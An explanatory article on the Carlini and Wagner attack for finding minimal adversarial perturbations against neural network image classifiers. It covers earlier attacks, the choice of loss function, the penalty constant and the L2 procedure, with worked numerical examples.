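# The Carlini and Wagner attack on neural network classifiers

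## Background: adversarial examples, distances and earlier attacks

The Carlini and Wagner attack is a method for finding the smallest change to an input that makes a neural network misclassify it. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, computer security researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, described it in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Most people who run it are researchers who want to know how small a change fools a particular network, often one recently proposed as hard to fool. The altered input is called an adversarial example. The change is called a perturbation and written δ, so an original input x becomes x' = x + δ.

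Criminals seem to have little use for gradient-based attacks such as Carlini and Wagner's. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which deals with software that detects hostile network traffic, calls these attacks powerful for research but impractical for real intruders, who cannot see inside the deployed model. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues, working with industry, could not identify anyone who computes gradients to craft real-world attacks. They may have missed cases.

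### A classifier and its gradients

A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. Suppose the input is a greyscale image of only four pixels, x = (0.5, 0.7, 0.3, 0.8), where 0 is black and 1 is white, and the labels are cat, dog and bird. The network first computes a raw score for each label. These scores are the logits, Z. In a real network they come out of many nonlinear layers, but for this toy classifier let them be simple sums:

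- Z(cat) = 2x₁ + x₃ + x₄ = 2.1
- Z(dog) = x₂ − x₃ + x₄ = 1.2
- Z(bird) = 0

A final step, softmax, turns the logits into probabilities, F. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which here gives 0.65 for cat, 0.27 for dog and 0.08 for bird. The classifier chooses the class with the highest probability, so it labels the image a cat.

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability for a given label, so it is higher when the probabilities fit that label worse. It is 0.42 for cat and 1.32 for dog. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy of the correct labels. An attacker can change the pixels instead, without changing the weights.

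The attacker needs a gradient with respect to the input, which lists how fast a quantity changes as each pixel gets brighter. Suppose an image has four pixels, the classifier's cat logit exceeds its dog logit by 0.9, and the gradient of that difference is (2, −1, 2, 0). Brightening the first pixel by 0.01 increases the difference by 0.02, and brightening the second by the same amount reduces it by 0.01. Brightening the fourth doesn't change the difference because it raises both logits equally. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train networks, computes the whole gradient in one forward and one backward pass.

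Computing this exactly requires white-box access, which means full knowledge of the network, including its weights. Carlini and Wagner assumed such access, according to the slides of their talk *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. In their threat model (what the attacker knows and wants), the adversary has the model's parameters and aims to construct adversarial examples. This assumption favours the attacker, but a researcher testing a defence normally has the weights. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) also listed weaker attackers in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, such as one who can only submit inputs and read the labels.

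Keeping a network secret also gives only partial protection, because an adversarial example made on one network sometimes fools another, a property called transfer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues tested this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) with six classifiers of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel images. Examples that always fooled the network they were made on caused error rates of 2% to 87% on the others.

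### Measuring the change

Which perturbation is smallest depends on how distance is measured. The L0 distance is the number of pixels changed. The L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any one pixel. A perturbation's distortion is its size under the chosen distance.

Each perturbation below is the smallest, under one of the distances, that brings the toy image to an exact tie between cat and dog. Increasing any of them slightly makes the classifier label the image as a dog.

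| Perturbation δ | L0 | L2 | L∞ | Smallest under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.45, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | L0 |
| (−0.20, 0.10, −0.20, 0) | 3 | 0.30 | 0.20 | L2 |
| (−0.18, 0.18, −0.18, 0) | 3 | 0.31 | 0.18 | L∞ |

The third pixel affects the lead as much as the first, but changing it alone cannot erase the lead. It starts at 0.3 and would have to fall to −0.15, which would violate the box constraint that every pixel of the changed image must stay between 0 and 1.

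Small distances roughly represent changes that a person would overlook, but they do not cover everything an attacker might try. Carlini (2022), in *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, wrote that the original paper should have made this clear, since in many security settings an attacker can make large changes or create an entirely new input.

### Smallest change, fixed budget, and what either one proves

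The Carlini and Wagner attack is a minimum-norm attack, which searches for the closest adversarial example to each input. A fixed-budget attack searches for the worst error it can cause with a perturbation of a permitted size. On the toy image, an L∞ budget of 0.1 can reduce the cat's lead by at most 0.5, so a fixed-budget attack fails. With a budget of 0.2, it succeeds. A minimum-norm attack would return the threshold, 0.18. *AttackBench* (2024) treats the minimum-norm problem as more complex because the attacker has to find a valid adversarial example and also make its perturbation small.

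A successful attack gives only an upper bound on robustness. Suppose an attack on the toy image returns the last perturbation in the table, just past the tie. Its L2 length is 0.31, so the smallest successful L2 perturbation can be no longer than that. The true minimum is 0.30, but the attacker cannot tell from the result that a shorter perturbation exists. A failed attack is even weaker evidence, because the network may be robust or the attack may have searched badly.

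A proof can give a lower bound on the smallest distortion that fools the network. *CNN-Cert* (2018) defines a certified lower bound as a size at or below which no perturbation changes the label. The smallest distortion that fools the network then lies between this bound and the size of the best attack found. Finding it exactly is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and set negative ones to zero, so no known method does it efficiently in general. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports that a verifier still either computes approximate bounds or needs more computation to give a complete answer.

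The gap between the bounds can be wide. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compares proved L∞ bounds with the results of a gradient attack on ten MNIST images. For networks trained normally or on adversarial examples, the attack's bound was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the proved one. The sample is small, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from a weak proof and how much from a weak attack.

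Carlini and Wagner's slides list the same two ways to evaluate a defence, proving that it is robust or constructing an attack, and they chose the second.

### The attacks that came before

**L-BFGS.** Szegedy and colleagues had already posed the problem that Carlini and Wagner set out to solve. Given an image x and a chosen wrong label t:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to C(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

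Here C(x) is the label the classifier assigns to x, and n is the number of pixel values. This is a targeted attack because the attacker chooses in advance which wrong label the classifier should assign. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label.

The trouble lies in the condition on the label. A label does not drift from cat to dog. It jumps at the boundary and is constant on either side, so it has no useful gradient to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition with a penalty:

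minimise c·‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The loss is the cross-entropy for the target label, which falls smoothly as the target becomes more probable. They minimised the sum with a box-constrained version of L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine that estimates curvature from recent gradients. The attack is named after this routine.

The constant c sets how heavily the objective weights distance from the original image. If c is too high, the solution stays near the original and never reaches the target, and if it is too low, the solution reaches the target with a larger perturbation than necessary. Szegedy and colleagues therefore solved the problem repeatedly for different values of c. They wrote of looking for the minimum c that works, which is confusing because their c multiplies the distance, so a larger value gives a smaller perturbation and the best value is the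 largest that still succeeds. Carlini and Wagner applied their constant to the penalty for missing the target, so the smallest successful value is the natural choice.

This procedure would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the procedure gives an approximation. Szegedy and colleagues still found a close adversarial example for every sample they tried. On one small MNIST network, the adversarial examples that reduced accuracy to zero had an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel (root mean square), or an L2 distance of about 1.6 over the whole image. Random noise was far less effective, and the network still labeled about half the digits correctly when heavy noise had made them hardly readable.

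Minimizing cross-entropy keeps pushing the image toward the target class after the label has flipped, when the only remaining goal is to shorten the perturbation. In the toy image, the cross-entropy for dog is still 0.80 at the tie between cat and dog. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) notes that the two formulations differ only in this term, for which Carlini and Wagner used a penalty on the logits that drops to zero once the target leads.

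**Fast gradient sign.** L-BFGS was slow, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a method that needs a single gradient:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

J is the cross-entropy for the correct label y, and ∇J is its gradient with respect to the input. Every pixel moves by the same amount ε, in the direction that raises the loss. The method is based on the idea that networks behave largely linearly. If a linear score has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, changing each input by ε can shift the score by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels while the L∞ distance stays at ε. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the method produced an error rate of 99.9% in a simple softmax classifier and 89.4% in a stronger network.

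It does not try to find the smallest change. On the toy image with ε = 0.2, it produces (0.3, 0.9, 0.1, 0.6), which the classifier labels a dog, at an L2 distance of 0.40, although 0.30 would be enough. It changes the fourth pixel as much as the others, even though that pixel does not affect the choice between cat and dog.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, applied the fast gradient sign step many times at a small size, clipping after each step so that no pixel differed from its original value by more than ε. They also made a targeted version, which lowers the loss for a chosen label instead of raising it for the correct one. In both versions, the attacker sets ε in advance.

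The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), from Papernot and colleagues, tries to keep the L0 distance, the number of changed pixels, small. It uses gradients to score pixels by how much they raise the target class while lowering the rest, changes the best pair, and repeats until the label flips or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit. It uses pairs because few single pixels have both effects, and one pixel can offset a small shortcoming in the other. On MNIST it reached the chosen target 97% of the time and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 out of 784. JSMA chooses each pair greedily, so 32 is not guaranteed to be near the minimum. In colour images it counts a change to each colour channel separately. Carlini and Wagner doubted that this was a meaningful threat model, but reported comparisons with changes counted by channel and by pixel.

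**DeepFool.** *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) builds on the linear case, which has an exact solution. If a classifier is linear, the smallest L2 change that reaches another label is a straight step to the nearest boundary. For a lead f with gradient w, the step is −f·w/‖w‖². The toy image has f = 0.9 and ‖w‖² = 9, which gives (−0.2, 0.1, −0.2, 0), the L2 row of the table. Real networks are not linear, so the attack treats the network as linear around the current point, takes the step, and repeats until the label changes. The attack is untargeted, and *DeepFool* states that it may not find the smallest change.

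They also compared its speed and perturbation size with those of earlier attacks. On one MNIST network, DeepFool took 110 milliseconds to find a perturbation, with an average L2 length 0.20 times that of the image. L-BFGS took more than 4 seconds, and its average was 0.25. Fast gradient sign took only 20 milliseconds, but its perturbations were as long as the images themselves. DeepFool was therefore faster than L-BFGS and found smaller perturbations, but unlike L-BFGS it did not let the attacker choose the label.

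### Publication

Carlini and Wagner released their preprint in August 2016. They presented three attacks, one for each distance, and used them against defensive distillation, then a leading defence. Carlini later recalled that they thought the attack too simple to be impressive and had meant it for a workshop, AISec. When the workshop moved its deadline, they submitted to Euro S&P, a more respected conference. One reviewer replied with a single sentence saying that it was not a computer security paper. In the final reviews, the reviewers found "no real insights" in it, and the conference rejected it.

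*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in San Jose in May 2017. By Carlini's count in 2022, it had become the sixth most cited paper from any computer security conference. The paper did not name the attack, which people at Berkeley called the "optimization attack".

In a 2022 essay, Carlini also admits that the paper reads as if adversarial machine learning began in 2014. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) traces work on evading spam filters and intrusion detectors back at least to Dalvi and colleagues in 2004 and Lowd and Meek in 2005. Biggio and colleagues had used gradients to evade classifiers by 2013. Carlini had not read the early papers, but thought that reading them would probably not have changed the attack much, because the problems were different enough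 to need new approaches. However, newcomers now use the paper as an introduction to the field and learn a shortened version of its history.

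## Stating the attack as an optimisation problem

Carlini and Wagner start from the problem that Szegedy and colleagues had posed, written so that it covers all three distances:

minimise D(x, x + δ) subject to C(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

D is the L0, L2 or L∞ distance, and t is again the label the attacker wants.

The box constraint is the easier of the two conditions, because it applies to each pixel separately and an attack can enforce it by clipping. The label condition is harder, because the label changes only at the decision boundary and so provides no useful gradient. In the toy image from the previous section, the cat logit leads the dog logit by 0.9. Moving the image 10%, 50% and 90% of the way to the tie leaves the label as cat but reduces the lead to 0.81, 0.45 and 0.09, so an optimiser can use the lead instead of the label.

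*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* therefore swaps the label for a function f that has to meet one condition:

C(x + δ) = t if and only if f(x + δ) ≤ 0

The "if" matters because an attack that gets f down to zero should have fooled the network. The "only if" matters because an attack that has already fooled the network should not have to go further. Carlini and Wagner then move f out of the constraints and into the objective:

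minimise D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Optimisation textbooks call this a penalty method. Images without the target label are now allowed, but each one incurs a penalty of c times the value of f, where c is a positive number called the penalty constant. For the L2 attack, the first term is the square of the distance. *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* (2020) gives the general version, which raises an Lp distance to the power p and leaves L0 and L∞ unchanged. Squaring changes how the objective responds to c, but not which perturbation is shortest.

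### Seven candidates for f

Many functions could replace the label, and Carlini and Wagner listed seven. In the table, F(t) and Z(t) are the target's probability and logit, F(other) and Z(other) are the highest probability and logit among the remaining classes, and loss is the cross-entropy for the target. A superscript plus means that negative values are replaced with zero. Softplus(u) = log(1 + eᵘ) is a smooth version of this operation, and all logarithms are natural. The two numerical columns give the value of each formula, as printed, for the toy example with dog as the target, at the original image and at the nearest point where cat and dog tie.

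| | Printed formula | Original (cat) | Tie with dog | Meets the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | −loss + 1 | −0.32 | 0.20 | No |
| f2 | (F(other) − F(t))⁺ | 0.39 | 0 | Yes |
| f3 | softplus(F(other) − F(t)) − log 2 | 0.21 | 0 | Yes |
| f4 | (0.5 − F(t))⁺ | 0.23 | 0.05 | "If" only |
| f5 | −log(2F(t) − 2) | undefined | undefined | No |
| f6 | (Z(other) − Z(t))⁺ | 0.90 | 0 | Yes |
| f7 | softplus(Z(other) − Z(t)) − log 2 | 0.55 | 0 | Yes |

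f1 has the wrong sign. It is already below zero for an image that the classifier labels a cat, and it rises as the image becomes more like a dog, so minimising it would drive the image away from the target. f5 has no value anywhere. A probability is at most 1, so 2F(t) − 2 is never positive, and the logarithm of zero or a negative number is not a real number.

f4 has a milder fault. A target with a probability of at least 0.5 does win, apart from an exact tie, but with three or more classes it can win with less. Just past the tie in the toy image, the classifier chooses dog with a probability of 0.45 and f4 is still 0.05. An attack that waited for f4 to reach zero would make a larger change than it needed.

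Carlini wrote in a 2022 essay that two equations in the list are wrong, in trivial ways that rescaling a constant would fix, and that the final attack doesn't use them. He doesn't say which two, but f1 and f5 are the obvious candidates. An earlier draft of *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* suggests how the errors arose. Its functions measured escape from the correct label s, with f1 = −loss + 1 for that label and f5 = −log(2 − 2F(s)). Both fall as the correct label loses probability, as they should for an attack that accepts any wrong label. The published list replaces s with t, but a line beneath it still defines s as the correct class, even though no formula uses it. The sign errors were probably introduced when the formulas were rewritten for t.

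The obvious repairs to f1 and f5 do not show which functions the experiments used. Reversing the sign of f1 gives loss − 1. Deleting the "− 2" from f5 gives −log(2F(t)), which equals loss − log 2. These differ only by a constant, so they have the same gradient everywhere and should lead an optimiser to the same images. But the published results for f1 and f5 differ by about a fifth, so at least one of those rows must come from some other function. A reader should not treat the f5 row as a test of any particular formula.

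### The comparison on MNIST

Carlini and Wagner tried every function on 1,000 random MNIST instances, tuning c afresh each time. They combined each function with three ways of enforcing the box constraint. The figures below are for the method they adopted, a change of variable that uses tanh to keep pixels in range. Each cell gives the mean L2 distortion and the share of instances on which the attack succeeded. For each image, the target was the easiest of the nine wrong digits, a random one, or the hardest.

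| | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 2.46 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| f2 | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| f3 | 4.54 (77%) | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| f4 | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| f5 | 1.97 (100%) | 3.58 (100%) | 6.42 (100%) |
| f6 | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| f7 | 1.96 (100%) | 3.53 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

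The means cover successful attacks only, so they can be meaningfully compared only between functions with the same success rate, or on instances where both succeeded. In the middle column, f2 has a lower mean than f6 (3.22 against 3.47), but it failed on 56% of the instances. Its mean also falls from left to right as the targets get harder, because f2 then succeeds only where a small change is enough. When the attack instead enforced the box by clipping the image after each step, f2 succeeded on 74% of the random targets and its mean rose to 15.06.

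Among the functions that always succeeded, f6 had the smallest mean distortion in every column. With random targets, its mean was 20% below that of f1. Its advantage over f7 was under 2%. In the earlier draft, which used a different network and accepted any wrong label, f5 and f6 tied at 1.11, and f7 had a mean of 1.13. With clipping after each step, f7 did better in that draft, with 1.14 against 1.27 for f6. The results therefore give strong reason to avoid f2, f3 and f4, but only weak reason to prefer f6 to f7.

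Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy (f1) the worst performer and put the gap between best and worst at a factor of three. This overstates how badly cross-entropy did in their published results, where it always succeeded and its mean distortion was between 18% and 34% above that of f6 across all nine combinations of target and box method. The functions f2 and f3 had much larger means, more than four times that of f6. The ranking of the functions was the same on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, so the paper prints only the MNIST figures.

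The comparison can rank the functions, but f6's mean distortion of 3.47 is a poor estimate of how much change an MNIST digit needs. In the paper's main results, the L2 attack on MNIST with random targets has a mean distortion of 1.76, about half as much. The paper does not explain the difference.

Carlini and Wagner chose f6, the logit margin loss, which measures how far the target's logit is below the largest other logit and has a minimum of zero. Their final version replaces that minimum with −κ, so that an attacker can require the target's logit to exceed all the others by at least κ. They kept κ at 0 for their main attacks.

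### Why raw probabilities give a poor gradient

f2, f3 and f4 all work with probabilities, and softmax flattens these almost completely when a class is far behind. Suppose there are only two classes and the target trails by 14 logits. Its probability is then about 8 × 10⁻⁷, and raising its logit slightly increases that probability at a rate of only 8 × 10⁻⁷ per unit. With the target 7 logits behind, the rate is about 9 × 10⁻⁴, a thousand times higher. At the tie it is 0.25. The slope of the logit margin is 1 the whole way.

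No single value of c suits a path like that. Carlini and Wagner's argument uses the unsquared distance in the objective. Moving away from the original image then increases the distance at a rate of 1, so the first step lowers the objective only if c times the gradient of f exceeds 1. They report an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ (about one millionth) around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. The start of the path therefore requires a c of about a million, but with the same c, the penalty at the end is about half a million times as steep as the distance. Gradient descent then follows the steepest decrease in f, and the length of the perturbation has almost no effect on its direction. When they tried constants from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, the average c for f4 was indeed 10⁶.

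If the distance is squared, its slope is zero at the original image, so any positive c produces some movement. But the search stalls when twice the length of the perturbation equals c times the gradient. With c = 1 and a gradient of 2⁻²⁰, that happens at a length of about 5 × 10⁻⁷, far less than one brightness level in an ordinary image, so the attack still needs a huge c to move the image any meaningful distance.

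To check that logits behave better, Carlini and Wagner took the first 1,000 test images from both MNIST and CIFAR-10, made an adversarial example from each, and followed the straight line from each image to its adversarial example. The target's logit rose almost linearly along the line, with a correlation above 0.9. A logit that rises linearly makes the probability follow an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at the start and steep later. The check covers only lines that end at examples the attack had already found, so it doesn't show that the logits are close to linear in other directions or on images where an attack fails.

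The paper also applies this explanation to f1, and attributes the 2⁻²⁰ measurement to f1 by name, although the surrounding argument is about f4. The explanation fits f4, whose gradient is the gradient of F(t) with the sign reversed until the target reaches a probability of 0.5. It cannot be right for ordinary cross-entropy, because taking the logarithm cancels the flattening. The slope of −log F(t) with respect to the target's logit is −(1 − F(t)), which is close to −1 when the target's probability is near 0. A slope of that size also agrees better with the results, since an attack with a vanishing gradient would be unlikely to have succeeded on all 1,000 instances.

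(Rounding can still reduce the gradient of cross-entropy to exactly zero when a computer calculates the probabilities first, as happens in networks trained by defensive distillation.)

The weakness of cross-entropy, already seen in L-BFGS, is that it keeps pushing the image away from the original after the label has changed. A case small enough to solve by hand shows how the logit margin loss differs and also tests the paper's claims about c.

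### What c does, with two pixels

Carlini and Wagner describe the constrained and penalised problems as equivalent, in the sense that for some c > 0 the two have the same optimal solution. They give no proof. Consider an image of two pixels, x = (0.5, 0.5), and a classifier with two classes whose logits are linear. The target trails by 1, and the gradient of the target's logit minus the current label's logit is (3, 4). The attack minimises

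δ₁² + δ₂² + c · (1 − 3δ₁ − 4δ₂)⁺

The shortest perturbation that closes the gap points along the gradient. The gradient has length 5, so a perturbation of length s in that direction closes 5s of the gap. The shortest one therefore has length 0.2 and is δ = (0.12, 0.16), which gives the image (0.62, 0.66), well inside the box. Making δ any longer changes the label.

The penalised problem has the same answer only if c is large enough. Before the perturbation reaches the boundary, the gradient of the objective is 2δ − c(3, 4), which is zero at δ = (c/2)(3, 4). That point lies short of the boundary when c is small and reaches it when c = 2/25 = 0.08. For any larger c, the minimum stays on the boundary, because crossing it would lengthen the perturbation without reducing f further.

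| c | Minimum of the objective | Gap left | Length of first gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | (0.03, 0.04) | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| 0.04 | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 0.08 | (0.12, 0.16) | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.10 | (0.12, 0.16) | 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | (0.12, 0.16) | 0 | 0.50 |

At c = 0.04, a perfect optimiser stops halfway to the boundary, where the objective reaches its minimum of 0.03. The objective is 0.04 at both the original image and the boundary. Running the search for longer would not help, because the penalty has too little weight.

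At c = 1 the minimum is in the right place, but gradient descent has trouble reaching it. The last column assumes plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.1. The first step at c = 1 is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, two and a half times as far as necessary. The penalty is then zero, so the next steps only shrink the perturbation, to 0.4, 0.32, 0.256 and 0.205. Another step shrinks it to 0.164, which is back across the boundary, so the penalty returns and the following step increases the length to 0.631. This cycle repeats without settling. An attack that kept the shortest successful perturbation would still return 0.205, which is close to the best possible. With c = 0.1 the steps are smaller, and the search first crosses the boundary on its eighth step, at a length of 0.208.

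Cross-entropy needs a more exact c than the logit margin loss. In this example, the logit margin loss has the same minimum for every c from 0.08 upward, while cross-entropy gives the right answer only at c = 0.16. At c = 1, the minimum for cross-entropy is a perturbation of length 0.485, more than twice the shortest, because moving further out still lowers the loss. The same holds for f7, which equals cross-entropy minus log 2 when there are only two classes.

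The example also shows that squaring the distance makes the solution change gradually with c. With the plain distance, each unit of movement towards the boundary adds 1 to the objective and reduces the penalty term by 5c. The best choice is therefore not to move at all when c = 0.19, but to move all the way to the boundary when c = 0.21. With the squared distance, a c that is slightly too small still produces an image close to the boundary.

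No single value of c suits every network, because the effect of c depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit in the example by ten would leave all labels and the smallest perturbation unchanged, but would lower the threshold for c from 0.08 to 0.008.

### How far this carries over to real networks

The two-pixel objective is convex, with one boundary and one minimum, and the gradient of the gap is the same everywhere. A deep network need not have any of these properties, and even the claim of equivalence can fail for a general classifier. If the gap closed as (1 − 5s)² instead of 1 − 5s, it would flatten out just before reaching zero. The minimum would then lie at s = 5c/(1 + 25c), which is below 0.2 for every finite c, so the gap would never close completely.

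This objection does not apply to networks built from ReLU units, such as those that Carlini and Wagner trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their logits are made up of finitely many linear pieces, so the gap cannot flatten out in that way. With the logit margin loss and squared L2 distance, a large enough finite c therefore makes the two problems match, provided that some image in the box has the target label. But the c required can be much larger than an estimate based on the slope at the boundary. For example, the target logit might come within 0.01 of the largest logit at a distance of 0.1 from the original and then fall back, while the nearest adversarial example is at 0.2. At c = 1 the near miss has an objective of 0.02 and the adversarial example 0.04, so the minimum is an image without the target label. The adversarial example has the lower objective only when c is above 3.

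Raising c doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find an adversarial example. The equivalence applies to the best solution of each problem, but gradient descent moves downhill from its starting point and can get stuck at a point that narrowly fails to be adversarial. A run can therefore fail even if the network isn't robust, for example because c was too small or the search got stuck.

Carlini and Wagner measured the effect of c on MNIST with f6, using values from 0.01 to 100. Below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded. Above 1 it always succeeded but found longer perturbations, roughly as the two-pixel case suggests. The earlier draft of *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports the same test with f2. There the attack needed a c of at least 1, gave stable results up to 100, and became less effective beyond that. The networks differed, so the two ranges are not strictly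 comparable.

Carlini and Wagner used the smallest c for which the attack succeeds, which they found with a modified binary search. In 70% of cases, the resulting perturbation was within 5% of the best result from any c they tried, and in 98% it was within 30%. These figures support the rule for choosing c, but they don't measure how far the method's perturbations are from the true smallest perturbation.

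### Avoiding the search for c

Searching for c is slow because every value requires a new optimisation. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) makes this its main criticism of penalty methods, and proposes estimating the right weight during the optimisation instead. For the two-pixel image, that weight is 0.08. This weight is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint, the rate at which the smallest squared distance grows as the gap to be closed gets wider.

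An augmented Lagrangian adds two terms to the distance: the constraint violation times the current estimate of the multiplier, and a penalty on the square of the violation. With the squared penalty alone, the minimum in the two-pixel case falls short of a length of 0.2 at every finite weight. At a weight of 1, it is 0.192. With a multiplier of 0.08, the minimum is at exactly 0.2 whatever the weight on the square. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025), which uses this method to find a single perturbation that works across a set of inputs, gives the same reason for including both terms. The multipliers help satisfy the constraints without requiring infinitely large penalty weights, and the squared terms guide the search while the multiplier estimates are still inaccurate.

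Another option is to keep the constraints and use a solver that accepts them. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, did this with PyGRANSO, a general-purpose solver for constrained problems, and proposed the result as a way to make existing attack packages more reliable and more general. With either approach, the network still makes the problem non-convex, so handling the constraint better can remove the need to search for c but doesn't guarantee finding the smallest perturbation.

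## Running the L2 attack step by step

The objective from the previous section leaves open choices such as how to keep pixels between 0 and 1, which optimiser to use, which values of c to try, and which of the images produced along the way to return. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* explains most of these choices for the L2 attack, and the program released with it, *l2_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016), contains the numerical settings.

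### The full procedure

The attacker starts with an image x, a target label t, a confidence κ (normally 0) and a network that returns logits. Carlini (2016) tells users of the code to run the network without its softmax step.

1. Shrink the pixel range very slightly so that no value is exactly 0 or 1, then compute w₀ = arctanh(2x − 1) for every pixel.
2. Set c = 0.001, with a lower bound of 0 and no upper bound.
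3. Set w = w₀ and reset the optimiser, Adam.
4. Compute the image x' = ½(tanh w + 1) and the objective ‖x' − x‖² + c · max(Z(other) − Z(t), −κ), where Z(other) is the highest logit among the other classes.
5. If the target leads by at least κ, and x' is closer to x than any earlier success, save x'.
6. Take one Adam step on w with a learning rate of 0.01. Repeat steps 4 to 6 up to 10,000 times.
7. If any image in this round succeeded, make c the new upper bound. Otherwise make it the new lower bound. If no value of c has worked yet, multiply c by ten. Otherwise move c to the midpoint of the two bounds.
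8. Repeat steps 3 to 7 until nine values of c have had their turn.
9. Round the saved image to whole grey levels, check its label again, and repair the image if the label has changed back.

Steps 1 to 8 follow the program. Step 9 is in the paper but not in the program, so a user who wants to save the result as an ordinary image file has to add it. The attack in the paper also restarts the search from random points, but the program does not.

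### Keeping every pixel in range

Carlini and Wagner compared three ways to enforce the box constraint. The simplest is to take an ordinary step and then clip, setting any pixel above 1 to 1 and any pixel below 0 to 0. This can cause problems with optimisers that use momentum, where each update depends partly on earlier steps. If a pixel has been rising by 0.05 a step when it reaches 1, clipping holds it there, but the accumulated momentum keeps pushing it outwards for a while after the gradient has reversed.

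Another option is to put the clipping inside the objective. The optimiser can then move a pixel's variable anywhere, and the network receives the clipped value. Values of 1.19 and 1.2 both become 1, so moving the variable between them doesn't change the network's input. The penalty f therefore has a gradient of zero for that pixel, which gives the optimiser no indication that darkening it would help.

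The third method, which they adopted, replaces each pixel with a function of a new variable w:

x' = ½(tanh w + 1)

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, x' lies between 0 and 1 for any value of w. The optimiser can therefore work on w without enforcing the box constraint.

The table gives the mean L2 distortion of each method on MNIST with the logit margin loss. All three succeeded on every instance.

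| | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping after each step | 1.95 | 3.41 | 5.89 |
| Clipping inside the objective | 2.18 | 4.11 | 7.50 |
| Substitution with tanh | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 |

Clipping inside the objective did 12% to 24% worse than tanh. Tanh and plain clipping performed almost equally well, with plain clipping slightly ahead for random and hard targets. The concern about clipping and momentum is reasonable in theory, but there is no sign of this problem in these figures.

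The substitution has a cost of its own, because it changes how strongly each pixel responds. The slope of x' with respect to w is ½(1 − tanh² w). Since tanh w = 2x' − 1, this equals ½(1 − (2x' − 1)²), which simplifies to

dx'/dw = 2x'(1 − x')

By the chain rule, the gradient for w is the gradient for the pixel multiplied by this slope. The slope is 0.5 at mid-grey (x' = 0.5) and only 0.0198 at x' = 0.99. At pure black or white, w would be infinite and the slope would be zero, so an attack that started exactly there could never change the pixel.

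That is why step 1 shrinks the range. Carlini's program places a white pixel at about 0.99999975, which corresponds to w = 7.6. The slope there is 5 × 10⁻⁷, a millionth of its value at mid-grey. The attack therefore starts from an image slightly different from the original, as Baidu (2019) notes in a comment in its version of the attack, but the difference is far smaller than one grey level. The tiny slope matters more, especially on MNIST, where most of each image is pure black background.

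### What Adam does with these gradients

Adam is an optimiser that keeps a running average of each variable's gradient and divides it by the typical size of that variable's recent gradients, so variables move at similar speeds whether their gradients are large or small. Carlini and Wagner tried plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam. All three found equally good adversarial examples, but Adam was much faster.

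Adam suits the tanh substitution well. Under plain gradient descent, the slope of the tanh function shrinks both the gradient for w and the effect of w on the pixel. A pixel at 0.99 would therefore move about 640 times less than a mid-grey pixel with the same loss gradient. Adam cancels most of the first reduction, so the pixel moves about 25 times less.

A white pixel can still take a few hundred iterations to change noticeably. With a learning rate of 0.01, Adam changes w by roughly 0.01 per iteration at first, and w has to fall from 7.6 to 2.3 before the pixel reaches even 0.99. At very small values of c, the pixel hardly changes because its gradient is smaller than the constant that Adam adds to its divisor to avoid dividing by zero. This constant is 10⁻⁸ by default in TensorFlow, the library the program uses. An attack with a low iteration limit therefore has to rely on the grey pixels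 or use a higher learning rate. In *Walking on the Edge* (2019), Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues allowed only 20 iterations for each c and set the learning rate on MNIST to 0.5.

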